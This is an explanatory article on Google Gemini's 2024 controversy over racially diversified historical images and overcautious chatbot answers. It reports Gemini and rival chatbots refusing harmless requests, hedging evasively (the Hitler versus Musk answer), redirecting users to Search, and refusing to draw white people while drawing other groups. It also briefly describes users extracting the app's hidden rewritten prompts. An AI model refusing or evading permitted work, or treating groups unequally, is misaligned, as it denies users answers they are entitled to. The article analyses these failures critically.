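# Google Gemini's 2024 Race Controversy and the Debate over Overcorrected AI Answers

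## What Gemini did in February 2024 and how Google responded

Gemini is a Google chatbot that answers questions in text and generates pictures on request. In February 2024 it produced pictures of Vikings, popes and Nazi-era German soldiers as people of colour, and it refused some requests for pictures of white people. On 22 February, three weeks after introducing the feature, Google stopped the app from generating images of people. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told staff that some of the app's answers were "completely unacceptable". Image generators were known to draw white people by default, and Google had tried to counter this. Its fix also affected requests where it did not belong, which commentators called overcorrection. Critics went further and accused AI companies of suppressing candid answers about differences between groups.

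### The launch

Google opened the chatbot to the public in March 2023 under the name Bard. It could not generate pictures until 1 February 2024, according to Google's release notes. In the launch post, *Bard’s latest updates*, Google offered the feature for free in most countries, for requests in English. The pictures came from Imagen 2, a separate Google model that generates images from written descriptions. Google listed several safeguards, namely a watermark hidden in the pixels, limits on violent and sexually explicit content, and filters against pictures of named people. Unless its promise of "wide-ranging visuals" counts, Google did not mention any measure affecting the race or sex of the people pictured, and users discovered that measure themselves.

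A week later, on 8 February, Google renamed the chatbot Gemini. Hsiao (2024), in *Bard becomes Gemini*, explained that the new name reflected the family of language models that already powered the chatbot. This has since caused some confusion, because "Gemini" can mean either the app or the language models that generate its text. In February 2024, the app's images were generated by another model, Imagen 2.

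### The posts on X

The first widely shared complaint was about pictures of ordinary people rather than historical figures. In the week of 19 February, a former Google employee wrote on X that it was "embarrassingly hard" to get the app to "acknowledge that white people exist". He attached pictures it had generated for requests such as "generate a picture of a Swedish woman", and nearly all the women in them appeared to be people of colour. The business site Quartz described similar pictures from his requests for "an Australian woman" and "a German woman".

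Other users asked for historical images, in which errors were easier to prove. On 21 February one of them, Mike Wacker, posted the app's answer to "Can you generate images of the Founding Fathers?" The Founding Fathers were the white men who led the founding of the United States. *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge* (Morris, 2024) reproduced the post, in which Wacker added that asking for more historical accuracy had made the pictures less accurate. Someone who asked for an "image of a pope" got pictures of a woman and a Black man. A user who identifies as a Google research engineer typed "Paint me a historically accurate depiction of a medieval British king" and received a racially mixed set of rulers, one of them a woman, under text about "striving for historical accuracy and inclusivity".

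In that last request, the user had explicitly asked for accuracy, so vague prompting cannot explain the result. The picture lacked demographic accuracy, meaning a match between the race and sex of the people shown and those of the people who were really there. This test works for medieval kings but much less well for "an American woman", where no single picture is correct and the difficulty is how to represent a varied population in a handful of portraits. Robertson drew this distinction in *Google apologizes for ‘missing the mark’ after Gemini generated racially diverse Nazis*, an article for The Verge, while the story was still breaking.

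Robertson also observed that right-wing accounts did most of the promoting. Some of these accounts presented the pictures as part of a plot to erase white people. Elon Musk called Gemini "woke" and "racist", and within two days the story was on the cover of the New York Post, as Platformer's *Google hits pause on Gemini's people pictures* recounts. But one person who posted an image of the mixed-race German soldiers defended what Google was trying to do, and objected only that the app did it without nuance.

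### What journalists could reproduce

Most of these pictures reached the public as screenshots. A user can fake a screenshot or post only the worst of twenty attempts, and a chatbot may answer the same request differently an hour later. So it matters which results reporters obtained themselves.

Robertson and colleagues at The Verge ran the most informative tests, on 21 February. In one test, the mobile app responded to a request for "a German soldier from 1943" with illustrations of what looked like a white man, a Black man and an Asian woman. Robertson asked for "a US senator from the 1800s" and got a set that the app labelled "diverse", apparently showing three women of colour and an Asian American man. No woman served in the Senate until 1922, and the first to do so was white. These two results confirm the central complaint without relying on anonymous accounts.

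The reporters' tests gave less support to other claims. When Robertson asked for the Founding Fathers, the app returned group portraits of almost exclusively white men in white wigs. The request for "an American woman" produced a set that included two women who looked white. The app refused one Verge reporter's request for Vikings but gave Robertson a picture, which the article does not describe. By that afternoon Google had announced that it was working on a fix "immediately", so the app may have changed between the users' attempts and the reporters'. Ordinary variation between answers could also explain the difference.

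The evidence for the images of the 1943 soldier and the nineteenth-century senator is therefore strong. The evidence for those of the pope, the medieval king, the Vikings and the Black Founding Fathers comes from users' screenshots. Google never disputed the screenshots and soon conceded that the app had made inaccurate historical images, but it did not say which ones.

The evidence that Gemini refused to draw white people is less clear. Fox Business' *Google parent company value plummets losing $70 billion after Gemini AI scandal* reported that Fox News Digital asked the app several times for a picture of a white person, and that it refused each time on the grounds that such a picture "reinforces harmful stereotypes and generalizations about people based on their race". The article relied on a user's screenshot for the contrast that angered people most, in which the app refused to draw white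 people but then drew a Black family. Popular Science's *Google pauses Gemini image tools after AI generates ‘inaccuracies’ in race* urged scepticism about claims that went beyond historical figures, because the magazine could not replicate them. That failure is weaker evidence than it seems, since the only test the magazine describes took place on the morning of the pause, when the app would not draw anything at all. The magazine also made a stronger point, which is that some journalists said the app had refused requests for pictures of Black people as well as white people. Such refusals would make its behaviour erratic as well as lopsided.

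### Google's answers, from 21 to 27 February

In its first statement, on Wednesday 21 February, Google admitted to "inaccuracies in some historical image generation depictions". It said that generating a wide range of people was "generally a good thing", since people around the world use the app, but that Gemini was "missing the mark here". Jack Krawczyk, who led the product, wrote on X the same day that Google designs its image generation "to reflect our global user base" and would keep doing so for open-ended requests, such as a person walking a dog. He added that "historical contexts have more nuance to them" and that Google would tune the system further to allow for that.

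This response defended the policy but made an exception for history, and Google soon went further. On the morning of Thursday 22 February, it announced that it would "pause the image generation of people" and release an improved version "soon". Several outlets reported this as a shutdown of the whole image feature, though Google's wording covers only pictures of people. Meanwhile, critics accused Krawczyk of a history of politically charged views, and Musk attacked him by name. Krawczyk made his X account private, according to *Sundar Pichai blasts Google staff for offending customers with Gemini AI bias* (Hetzner, 2024).

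Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior vice president at Google, gave the fullest public explanation on Friday 23 February in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (2024). He apologised for images that were "inaccurate or even offensive" and attributed them to a push for variety that ignored context and a growing excess of caution. He named Imagen 2 as the underlying model. Its successor, Imagen 3, which some later papers blame, did not reach the app until August and cannot have produced the February pictures. Raghavan also set a standard for the app, that a user who asks for "a Black teacher in a classroom" or "a white veterinarian with a dog" should get exactly that. He promised "extensive testing" before the feature came back, but would not promise that the app would never embarrass Google again.

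Demis Hassabis, who runs the research division Google DeepMind, took questions at a trade conference in Barcelona on Monday 26 February. Quartz quoted him as saying that "a well-intended feature" had been applied "too bluntly". He hoped to have it back within "the next couple of weeks, few weeks". Shorter reports, including The Star's *DeepMind chief says Google’s bungled AI faces feature is returning soon* (2024), kept only "the next couple of weeks" and so recorded him as promising a return in about two weeks.

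On the evening of Tuesday 27 February, Pichai told staff in a memo that some of the app's responses had "offended our users and shown bias", and that "we got it wrong". Semafor's *Google CEO calls AI tool’s controversial responses ‘completely unacceptable’* (2024) printed the whole memo, and Google confirmed that it was genuine.

Both parts of that admission went further than anything Google had said before. The company had talked about inaccuracy, offence and caution, but had not used the word "bias" in its 21 February statement or in Raghavan's post. Raghavan had also apologised only for pictures, whereas Pichai opened with "problematic text and image responses". By then users were also circulating written answers, including one that treated Musk's influence on society as comparable to Adolf Hitler's. Pichai did not say whom the bias had favoured or harmed. Hetzner reported that Pichai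 admitted to favouritism towards ethnic minorities, but that is Hetzner's interpretation and does not appear in the memo.

Pichai promised "structural changes, updated product guidelines, improved launch processes, robust evals and red-teaming". Evals are standardised tests of a model's answers, and red-teaming means having people try to provoke bad answers before the public does. He blamed no individual or team and set no date for the feature's return, though NPR's *Google CEO Pichai says Gemini's AI image results "offended our users"* reports that he pledged a relaunch within weeks. He claimed there was already "a substantial improvement on a wide range of prompts". NPR found one example: the app had earlier answered that it was difficult to say whether libertarians or Stalin had done more harm, but now answered that Stalin was directly responsible for millions of deaths.

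### Shares and staff

Shares in Alphabet, Google's parent company, fell by as much as 4.4% on Monday 26 February, cutting its market value by more than $70 billion. Fox Business' *Google loses $96B in value on Gemini fallout* later used Dow Jones data to put the loss since the day of the pause at $96.9 billion, or 5.4%. The S&P 500, an index of large American companies, fell by 0.3% over the same days, so the market as a whole does not explain the drop. Gemini is the obvious candidate, but investors may have had other worries about Alphabet, and these figures don't show how much of the loss was due to each.

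The loss did not last. On 26 April, after a strong earnings report, Alphabet's shares rose 10% and the company closed at a valuation of $2.15 trillion, according to The Edge Malaysia. The gain of almost $200 billion was about twice what the company had lost in February.

Bloomberg's *Google Trims Jobs in Trust and Safety While Others Work* (2024) reported on 1 March that Google was laying off fewer than ten people from a trust and safety group of about 250. Such groups set limits on what the company's AI products will do and test them for risks. Despite the timing, nobody in the report connects the layoffs with Gemini. Google described the cuts as long planned, and its wider reorganisation had begun in mid-January, before the app could generate images. One of Bloomberg's sources also said that the group's members working directly on Gemini would keep their jobs. The controversy affected staff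 more clearly by adding to their work. Managers asked for volunteers to stand by over the weekend to start "rapid adversarial testing" of the app at short notice.

### The return of images of people

By Hassabis's estimate, Gemini should have been able to generate pictures of people again some time in March. Google announced the feature's return on 28 August (SiliconANGLE, *Google updates Gemini with new image generation model, custom Gem chatbots*, 2024), six months after the pause. It used a new image model, Imagen 3, and was at first available only to paying subscribers writing in English, as an "early access version".

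In its announcement, *New in Gemini*, Google credited technical improvements, better evaluation sets, red-teaming and "clear product principles", a list fairly close to what Pichai had promised in February. Google published no results from the new tests with the announcement, so outsiders could not tell from it how often the new system would put the wrong people in a historical scene. Google also ruled out photorealistic images of identifiable individuals and any depiction of minors, and warned that not every image would be perfect.

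According to Google's release notes for 9 October 2024, only subscribers could generate images of people at that point. Users of the free app began to get the feature in early 2025, about a year after the pause. Li reported in *Imagen 3 people generation starts appearing for free Gemini users* that it worked on only some of the free accounts that the news site 9to5Google checked.

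## Why the images were wrong: diversity added without regard to context

Google was trying to fix a real fault in image models. These models learn from captioned pictures collected from the web, largely from American and European sites, and tend to draw whatever most often appears with a word on those sites. The Washington Post tested Stable Diffusion XL, an openly available image model, by asking it for pictures of people receiving social services. It drew only non-white people, most of them with dark skin, although US Census Bureau data showed that 63% of food stamp recipients were white and 27% were Black.

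The models also exaggerate real differences. Science News Explores' *AI image generators tend to exaggerate stereotypes* describes research in which Stable Diffusion drew flight attendants only as women and software developers only as men, though women make up about three in five flight attendants and one in five software developers in the United States. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FAIRFLOW*, suggest that the usual way of training these models may favour the majority version of a subject, which would make a majority in the data nearly universal in the pictures.

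Filtering the training data can make this worse. OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* reports that filtering the training images created or amplified demographic biases. According to OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023), women appeared disproportionately often in the sexual images that the filters removed. The filtering therefore left the model with fewer pictures of women to learn from.

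### From the user's request to the picture

A company can try to correct these biases in the training data, inside the image model, or in the text that the model receives. Changing the text is by far the easiest because it needs no retraining. OpenAI did this in July 2022 for DALL·E 2, its image generator at the time. *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2* announced a technique for requests that describe a person without giving a race or gender, such as "firefighter". In an internal evaluation, users were 12 times more likely to say that the images included people of diverse backgrounds after the technique was applied. The announcement did not explain how the technique worked, but Ars Technica's *Google’s hidden AI diversity prompts lead to outcry over historically inaccurate images* (2024) explained that the system inserted words such as "Black", "female" or "Asian" into the request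 without showing them to the user.

OpenAI described the process more openly when it built DALL·E 3 into ChatGPT in October 2023. A language model expands the user's request into a longer description, and may add people's ethnicity or gender if the request leaves them open. The image model then draws from that description. The expansion is called prompt rewriting, and much of it has nothing to do with race. When Baum and Villasenor (2024), in *Rendering misrepresentation*, typed "generate a banana", the system turned it into a paragraph about a ripe, unpeeled banana on a white background.

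OpenAI also listed ways that rewriting a request could go wrong. It could change the request's meaning, and early versions had sometimes added people to scenes or given human characteristics to nonhuman things. The mix of people it produced might not match the population of "every, or even any, specific culture". OpenAI, Google's main competitor, published this fair description of the risk four months before the Gemini episode.

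The Gemini app had the same two-part structure. Tom's Guide's *Google made Gemini an 'over cautious' middle manager* compared the chatbot to a manager who takes a request, adds an interpretation and passes it to Imagen 2.

### What Google confirmed and what others inferred

Google has confirmed only part of this account. Raghavan wrote that Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people, because someone who asks for football players probably doesn't want to see only one ethnicity. That tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". Tuning can mean either further training or added instructions, and he did not say which Google had used. Google declined to answer The Washington Post's questions.

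The hidden words are therefore inferred, but the evidence for them is good. About two weeks before the pause, AI commentator Peter Gostev shared a prompt that made the app reveal the text it was sending to the image model. Maginative's *Why Google is Pausing Gemini's Ability to Generate Images* reports that the rewritten requests he saw explicitly mentioned different ethnicities. A user on X later got the app to describe a similar process, and Ars Technica judged the description consistent with how such systems work.

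Chatbots sometimes invent accounts of their own instructions, so neither extraction is conclusive. Better evidence came from users who asked for a person holding "a sign that says", left the rest blank, and reported that ethnic terms they had never typed appeared on the sign. That is hard to explain unless those terms were in the text that reached the image model.

Margaret Mitchell, who once co-led Google's Ethical AI team, told The Washington Post that the app might have diversified its images in two ways. It could add terms to the request, perhaps at random, so that "portrait of a chef" becomes "portrait of a chef who is Indigenous". It could also generate perhaps ten images and show the user the four with the darkest skin. The evidence suggests the first, although Google could have used both. Whatever the method, it did not affect every request. Before the pause, the app produced images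 of white people when the Post's reporter asked for a beautiful woman, a handsome man, an engineer and a teacher, among others.

Google released the feature with these flaws "mostly due to not thorough testing", according to its co-founder Sergey Brin (Fortune, 2024). Dave Willner, a former head of trust and safety at OpenAI, told Platformer that the problem was solvable but would take a lot of work, and that Google's team probably hadn't been given the resources to do it in the time available.

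### Why the remedy needs a test of context

An example with invented numbers shows how the fault arises. Suppose a user asks for four portraits, and for each one the rewriter picks at random from five ethnic groups, one of which is white, with equal chances. Each portrait then has an 80% chance of showing someone who is not white, and the chance that all four do is 0.8 to the fourth power, or about 41%.

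Assigning race at random is harmless for faces in a street crowd but wrong for the signers of the US Declaration of Independence, who were all white men. If each image has a one-in-five chance of showing a white person, a set of four will get the signers' race right only once in 625 attempts, on average.

Even if the rewriter picked "white" 60% of the time, roughly the white share of the US population, all four signers would be white in only 13% of sets. The rewriter should not choose race at random for a request like this, so it needs some way to recognise such requests.

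The rewriter can easily check whether the user has named a race or sex. Judging whether the setting fixes one is harder. The rewriter may miss the context and produce a diverse group of signers, or it may find a constraint where there is none and bring back the stereotype that the intervention was supposed to remove, with every chief executive shown as a white man.

Some of the pictures that critics mocked are hard cases for such a test. The Catholic Church bars women from the papacy, but The Washington Post pointed out that several of the cardinals then seen as contenders were Black men from African countries. It also noted archaeological evidence of Black people living in Viking-era Britain. A strict filter would block both a Black pope and a Black Viking, while a lax one would allow a group of Vikings with no white people in it, which is far less defensible than one Black Viking in a crowd.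 The test therefore has to account for the proportions of people in a picture as well as whether each person could have been there. Baum and Villasenor make the same point about the present, saying that street scenes in Reykjavik and Tokyo should not have the same mix of faces.

Their own experiments with DALL·E 3, in March and April 2024, suggest that OpenAI was using a cruder method than judging context. When asked for "a group of rich people", the prompt rewriter added the word "diverse", and slightly fewer than half of the 20 images showed some variety in skin tone. It did not add the word when asked for "rich people". "A successful person" produced 20 pictures of young men who all appeared to be white, even though none of the rewritten prompts mentioned ethnicity, gender or age. In that case the bias came from the image model, and the rewriter did nothing to counter it.

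OpenAI had tried a more careful version of prompt rewriting. The configuration it launched scored 64.0 on an internal test of whether the rewriting behaved as intended. Passing the prompt through a second language model raised the score to as much as 77.1, though the scores are meaningful only relative to each other. OpenAI launched without the second step, citing trade-offs between speed, performance and user experience.

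Reports about five weeks apart described Meta's image generator, Imagine, adding diversity where it did not fit and failing to show it when asked. Axios' *Meta AI creates ahistorical images, like Google Gemini* (2024) reported on 1 March that it drew Black popes, racially mixed Founding Fathers, and a group of Asian women for "a group of people in American colonial times". A request for professional American football players produced only women. In early April, *Meta's AI image generator fails to produce images of interracial couples* (Selman, 2024) described the same tool struggling to draw couples or friends of different races. A cause specific to Google would not explain Meta's errors.

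### How much accuracy the remedy costs

*The Factuality Tax of Diversity-Intervened Text-to-Image Generation* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduces DoFaiR, a test that measures how often a diversity intervention produces false history, which screenshots can't show. The test has 756 entries, each pairing a historical event with a group of people who took part. GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, labelled the races or sexes involved, using passages retrieved from Wikipedia. Two people checked 130 of the entries and found about 93% of the labels correct.

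The researchers asked DALL·E 3 and Stable Diffusion 2.0 to draw each group, first with a plain request and then with one of two added phrases, such as "from diverse racial groups". Software then classified the faces by sex and by seven racial categories. The researchers could not include Gemini because Google had paused its generation of pictures of people.

Their two most relevant measures here are "factual diversity divergence" and accuracy. Divergence is the number of groups in the picture minus the number actually present, divided by the number of possible groups. Accuracy is the share of possible groups that the picture correctly includes or leaves out. Suppose everyone at an event was white and the picture shows white, Black and East Asian people. The divergence is two extra groups out of seven possible groups, or 29%. The accuracy is five out of seven, or 71%, because the picture correctly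 includes white people and omits four other groups.

Wan and colleagues report that the two phrases raised divergence by 181.66% on average and cut accuracy by 11.03%. Both are proportional changes, and the first sounds more dramatic than it is. It averages a rise of about 57% for race with one of about 307% for gender, where the starting value was very small. The scores for DALL·E 3, averaged over the two phrases, are easier to interpret:

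| DALL·E 3 | Plain request | With diversity phrase | With phrase and retrieved facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race: divergence | 19.0% | 29.7% | 14.7% |
| Race: accuracy | 64.9% | 56.5% | 69.0% |
| Gender: divergence | 5.2% | 21.2% | 4.7% |
| Gender: accuracy | 78.4% | 70.7% | 78.4% |

On race, DALL·E 3 went from getting about four and a half of the seven groups right to getting four right. Its pictures were fairly inaccurate even before anyone added a phrase. Some of that inaccuracy may come from the face-classifying software, and some from DALL·E 3's rewriting of prompts, which applies to plain requests too. Stable Diffusion's accuracy on race fell less, from 63.7% to about 60%. This may be because it follows written instructions less closely. If so, a blunt instruction reduces accuracy more in a model that follows instructions better. The gender figures need extra caution because one phrase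 has identical scores for both image models on all four of the paper's measures, probably through a copying error.

The table's last column shows the remedy that the researchers propose. A language model reads Wikipedia passages about the event and writes the group's real composition into the prompt before the image model draws anything. The results on race were better than even those from the plain request. The test favours this method, since the passages come from the same kind of Wikipedia search that produced the answer key. When the language model relied on its own knowledge instead, the results were less consistent. Telling it to "think step by step" was not enough either. In some cases it correctly identified that only men had taken part in an event, but then planned how to add women because the diversity phrase was still in the prompt.

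### Whether variety and accuracy are opposites

That result suggests that designers can sometimes make a picture more accurate without dropping the intervention. Shaw, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Unsettling the Hegemony of Intention*, go further and reject the idea that designers must trade diversity off against factual accuracy or the user's wishes. They point to *Hamilton*, the widely acclaimed Broadway musical in which people of colour play the Founding Fathers. However, *Hamilton*'s audiences understand the purpose of the casting, whereas Gemini's users asked for a picture and got one shaped by someone else's decision.

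Researchers built an "agonistic" interface, from the Greek word for struggle, which searches Wikipedia for controversies about the subject of a request. It offers several interpretations, each with a reason and a source, and generates an image only after the user chooses one. Twenty-nine people used this and three other interfaces to make collages about a human subject. One of the others rewrote users' requests to add diversity without telling them, following an instruction reportedly leaked from DALL·E.

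With the agonistic interface, participants gave diversity as a reason for including an image 48% of the time, compared with 28% with silent rewriting. They often rejected the silently diversified pictures as inauthentic or untrue. The study is small, and it measured reflection, not demographic accuracy. Explaining a controversy to participants may also have prompted them to mention it. Still, the result is a good argument for telling users what a system has added. Telling them is less helpful when they want one quick picture of a medieval king, because accuracy and uninvited variety conflict in that case.

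### Which error is more common now

Too little diversity is now a more common error than too much, at least in the image models that researchers have tested directly. *Beyond Overcorrection* (Friedrich, Welsch and colleagues, 2025) measured both errors with DivBench, a set of 60 prompts. Twenty prompts, such as "farmer" and "CEO", leave race and sex open. Another 20 fix the sex, as "pope" does, and 20 fix the race, as "Maasai person" does. The researchers generated 100 images per prompt from each of nine models and had another AI model classify the people in them. Precision fell when a model showed people who did not fit the prompt, and recall fell when it left out people who could have appeared.

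Nearly all the models had high precision, meaning they rarely put the wrong people in a picture. Recall, which measures whether a model shows variety where it belongs, differed far more between models. Stable Diffusion (versions 1.5 to 3.5), FLUX, DALL·E 3 and Google's Imagen 3 all showed substantially too little variety. Adobe's Firefly was the exception, showing the most variety where it belonged but also more where it didn't. Firefly had the best combined score, followed by DALL·E 3, which ranked second mainly because of its precision. The combined score gives the two kinds of error equal weight, but the public clearly did not see them as equal in February 2024.

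Friedrich and colleagues tried several remedies on Stable Diffusion 3.5. Steering the pictures towards a random sex and race added variety, including where it didn't belong, as in the invented example above. Prompt rewriting, the technique widely blamed for Gemini's pictures, did best on every measure. The difference was that a language model first judged which attributes each prompt left open, and the system took a majority vote over several of its answers. Sixty prompts are too few to settle how well this would work on millions of people's requests, but the result suggests that rewriting itself was not Google's mistake.

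Newer commercial models show the same lack of variety. In *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, Balestri (2026) tested Google's Gemini Flash 2.5 Image and OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5 as available in late January 2026. He sent each model four neutral requests ("a person", "a human being", "an individual" and "someone", each with the word "photorealistic"), repeating each request 400 times, for 3,200 images in all. Software classified 95.9% of the people in Google's images and 96.9% of those in OpenAI's as white. It classified no one in Google's 1,600 images as Black or Asian. Two years earlier, Google had defended its intervention as a way to reflect its users around the world, and this model does very badly by that standard.

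Google's model drew women 93.7% of the time, while OpenAI's drew men 70.6% of the time. OpenAI's results varied greatly with the wording of the prompt, with "a human being" producing 99.2% men and "someone" producing 72.5% women. In 2023, University of Washington researchers had found that Stable Diffusion overrepresented light-skinned men when asked for "a person". Google's newer model also defaults to white people, but no longer to men.

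The racial figures depend on what the software counts as white. Google's model produced a wider range of skin tones than OpenAI's, including many medium ones, although Balestri thinks make-up and warm colouring may explain part of that. He tested the models through the companies' developer interfaces, not their chat apps. If the Gemini app still rewrites requests before the image model receives them, its users may see more variety than he did.

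## Refusals and evasive answers

Gemini drew the wrong people because it lacked a test for context, but Raghavan gave a separate reason for its occasional refusals to draw anyone. Over time, he wrote, the model "became way more cautious than we intended" and mistook "some very anodyne prompts" for sensitive ones. He was explaining the pictures, but users found similar caution in the app's written answers. They also found answers that were not cautious at all, and the public debate did not distinguish between these problems.

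### Four different behaviours

The simplest overcorrected answer is a refusal, a reply that declines the request. When Zeff and Germain asked Gemini "Where is Gaza" for *We Tested AI Censorship*, an article on the technology site Gizmodo, it suggested trying Google Search. Refusing makes sense when an answer would help someone do serious harm, but it is a fault when the request is harmless, as this one was. The user can at least see that the app hasn't answered, and can look elsewhere.

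Refusing a request for one group while granting it for another is worse, because it treats people unequally. Fox Business' *Racial bias in artificial intelligence* tested for this by changing only the race named in each request. The app drew a Black family, an Asian family and a Hispanic family but refused to draw a white one, citing a policy it had evidently not applied to the others. This result supports a user's earlier screenshot of the same contrast, which had angered people. The pattern depended on the wording, though. When reporters asked for a single person, the app refused all four races, but for every group except white people it offered pictures celebrating their "diversity and achievement" instead.

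Google's rivals had similar lapses. Meta's chatbot listed significant Black, Asian and Hispanic Americans but refused to list white ones. ChatGPT illustrated the achievements of white people with a picture of books, planets and a DNA helix that included no people.

An evasive answer is harder to spot than a refusal because it looks like a reply. In the best-known example, a user asked whether Elon Musk's memes or Adolf Hitler had done more harm to society. According to The Hub, a Canadian news site, the app replied, "It is not possible to say definitively who negatively impacted society more". The app's answer included the decisive fact that Hitler's actions had led to millions of deaths, but didn't draw the conclusion. The technology newsletter Stratechery reproduced a post in which the statistician Nate Silver wrote that he had replicated the result.

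Hedging is the right response when experts are divided, or when the answer depends on values that reasonable people weigh differently. An answer about whether the death penalty is just should set out more than one view, but the Hitler question involves neither kind of disagreement.

The app's responses were also one-sided. Stratechery reported that it called effective accelerationism, a movement that favours developing AI as fast as possible, a violent ideology. It also refused to write a brief about fossil fuels. Kleinman's *Why Google's 'woke' AI problem won't be an easy fix* describes a user asking whether it would be acceptable to misgender Caitlyn Jenner, a well-known trans woman, if nothing else could prevent a nuclear apocalypse. The app answered that it would "never" be acceptable, though Jenner herself said she would be fine with it. General caution can't explain why the app gave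 a firm answer to this question but not to the one about Hitler.

Taking a side on a truly contested question is the opposite error to evasion, but it is not an error when the evidence settles the question. A company that carelessly corrects one of these errors will cause the other. The Hub tried the Gemini app after the controversy and found its answers somewhat more sensible. The app replied that it was inaccurate to call Pierre Poilievre, then leader of Canada's Conservatives, "far right", though some of his opponents would say that this reply took a side.

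### How a chatbot becomes too cautious

Raghavan did not explain why the model had become so cautious. One likely cause is training on human ratings, in which people score a chatbot's answers and the company adjusts the model to produce more of the kind that score well. If raters score an offensive answer far below a needless refusal, the model learns to refuse questions that resemble those where its answers scored badly, even harmless ones. Micah Hill-Smith, founder of the research firm Artificial Analysis, told Zeff and Germain that this stage of training caused the refusals they found. He gave the example of a law student researching crimes, who would get nothing useful from a chatbot that had learned to avoid the subject altogether.

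A company can also put a classifier in front of the model, a separate program that blocks suspicious requests before the model sees them. Zeff and Germain thought this could explain why Gemini refused more than its rivals. Classifiers can be crude, because a request that quotes something offensive may look much like a request to produce it. In 2025, researchers tried to use a Gemini model to judge how heavily other replies had been censored, but it automatically blocked every attempt on safety grounds.

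Another kind of evasive answer is the fixed redirect, a stock reply that sends the user to Google Search whenever a question falls under a chosen topic. Raghavan recommended Search for current events and "hot-button topics" on the grounds that chatbots make things up. That is reasonable for questions about polling dates, which change and which a chatbot may get wrong. *DSA, AIA, and LLMs* (2025) found that Gemini answered only 2% of prompts about elections. ChatGPT answered far more of them but made mistakes, such as claiming that no EU country makes voting in European elections compulsory. The paper concluded that chatbots should restrict answers on critical topics unless their makers have other effective safeguards.

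The mechanism matters because Google has to add a redirect deliberately, whereas training can make a model too cautious unintentionally. Raghavan's phrase "over time" fits training better than a rule that someone switched on, but he did not confirm that training was the cause. The Gaza reply, with its stock advice to use Search, looks more like the result of a rule.

### Gizmodo's test of five chatbots

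About five weeks after the pause, Zeff and Germain gave the same 20 prompts to five chatbots and asked for answers of a paragraph or less. Gemini declined 10 of them. ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Meta AI each declined the same three of those 10, about popular pornography sites, hot-wiring a car and extracting the drug DMT. Grok, the chatbot from Musk's company xAI, declined none. Only Gemini declined the other seven, which included questions about whether undocumented immigrants help America's GDP and whether Donald Trump is a fascist.

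Zeff and Germain's test is decent evidence that Gemini was unusually restrictive that spring, but it shows little else. Each prompt counts for five percentage points, and the journalists chose prompts that companies would rather avoid and did not repeat them to see whether the answers changed. Google had also just been through a scandal and had good reason to tighten its limits, so the result can't show how the app behaved in early February. Zeff and Germain expected the restrictions to be temporary and did not present the test as conclusive.

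Refusal counts also leave out evasive answers. Grok did not refuse any questions, but like the other chatbots it equivocated on most of them, including how many genders there are. The questions on race that the article describes are about racism in American police forces and China's treatment of the Uyghurs, not group differences. All five chatbots answered the police question with some version of "it's complex".

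### The Indian government's complaint

In India, critics objected that Gemini had been too candid. Scroll.in's *‘IT Act violation’, says Union minister on Google AI tool’s reply* reports that a user on X posted the app's answers to similar questions about three leaders. Asked whether Prime Minister Narendra Modi is a fascist, the app replied that he was accused of introducing policies that some experts would call fascist. Its reasons included his party's Hindu nationalism, a crackdown on dissenters and violence against religious minorities. It called the same question about Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, "complex and highly contested". When asked about Trump, it replied that elections are a fast-changing topic and suggested Google Search.

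Rajeev Chandrasekhar, a minister responsible for technology, said that the answer about Modi broke India's rules for online platforms and several provisions of its criminal code. The government then issued an advisory, only months before a national election. The Internet Governance Project's *Unpacking India's New AI Advisory* (2024) reports that the advisory warned AI platforms not to permit bias or threaten the integrity of elections.

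The answer attributed the word "fascist" to experts, which is a fair way to handle a contested label, but it stated the crackdown and the violence as facts. The comparison with Trump is weaker evidence of bias than it looks. The reply about him mentions elections and not fascism, so his name probably triggered a fixed redirect. Pranesh Prakash, a technology policy expert, also pointed out that a chatbot can give opposite answers to the same question at different times.

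A company facing both this complaint and the one about Hitler may well conclude that refusing is the safest option. For *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026), the Oversight Board, which was set up to review content decisions at Meta, asked ten models from six companies to write flyers and poems critical of governments and leaders. The models refused 34% of the requests about countries that restrict speech and 14% of those about more permissive countries. Gemini 3 Pro refused to write a flyer against the King of Thailand, citing Thai law, although the request came from Australia. The Board could not tell whether training data, deliberate restrictions or something else had caused the difference.

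### Refusals since 2024

Google's caution about politics began before the image scandal. *The silence of the LLMs* (Urman and Makhortykh, 2025) found that Bard, as the Gemini app was then called, consistently refused to answer Russian-language questions about Vladimir Putin, even when Google Search had the answers. Bard was also more prone than other chatbots to make false claims about the Russian government's opponents, so its refusals did not make its other answers reliable. Urman and Makhortykh later tested Gemini and found that it restricted more political information than Google had officially confirmed.

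Newer tests have had mixed results. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* gave seven chatbots two political quizzes, and Gemini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 repeatedly refused to answer. OpenAI's models may be refusing less often. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) used material from Wikipedia and recorded refusal rates of 3.9% for GPT-4.1 and 1.2% for the newer GPT-5.

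Many such studies query the models through the programming interface that software developers use, not through the public website. To test whether this matters, Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues sent 100 sensitive statements to Gemini and ChatGPT both ways in October 2025. They concluded in *Dual Standards* (2026) that the web versions were consistently more restrictive.

The paper's evidence for Gemini only weakly supports that conclusion. One AI judge found the web reply more restricted in 18 cases and the interface reply in 9, while another counted 42 and 6. The two human judges, both co-authors of the paper, counted a nearly even 6 and 4. A classifier trained to detect censored replies found the opposite pattern, flagging 89% of Gemini's interface replies and 78% of its web replies. For ChatGPT, all the judges agreed on which replies were more restricted, though the human counts were only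 3 and 1.

### Political slant

A complaint from March 2026 shows how hard it is to judge slant from a single answer. Fox News reported that Wynton Hall, the author of a book on AI and politics, had asked Gemini which US senators had made statements that violated its hate speech policies. Using its "deep research" function, which compiles a report from many web pages, Gemini named several Republicans and no Democrats. Fox News reviewed a screen recording but did not publish the exact prompt or full output, or mention any repeat runs.

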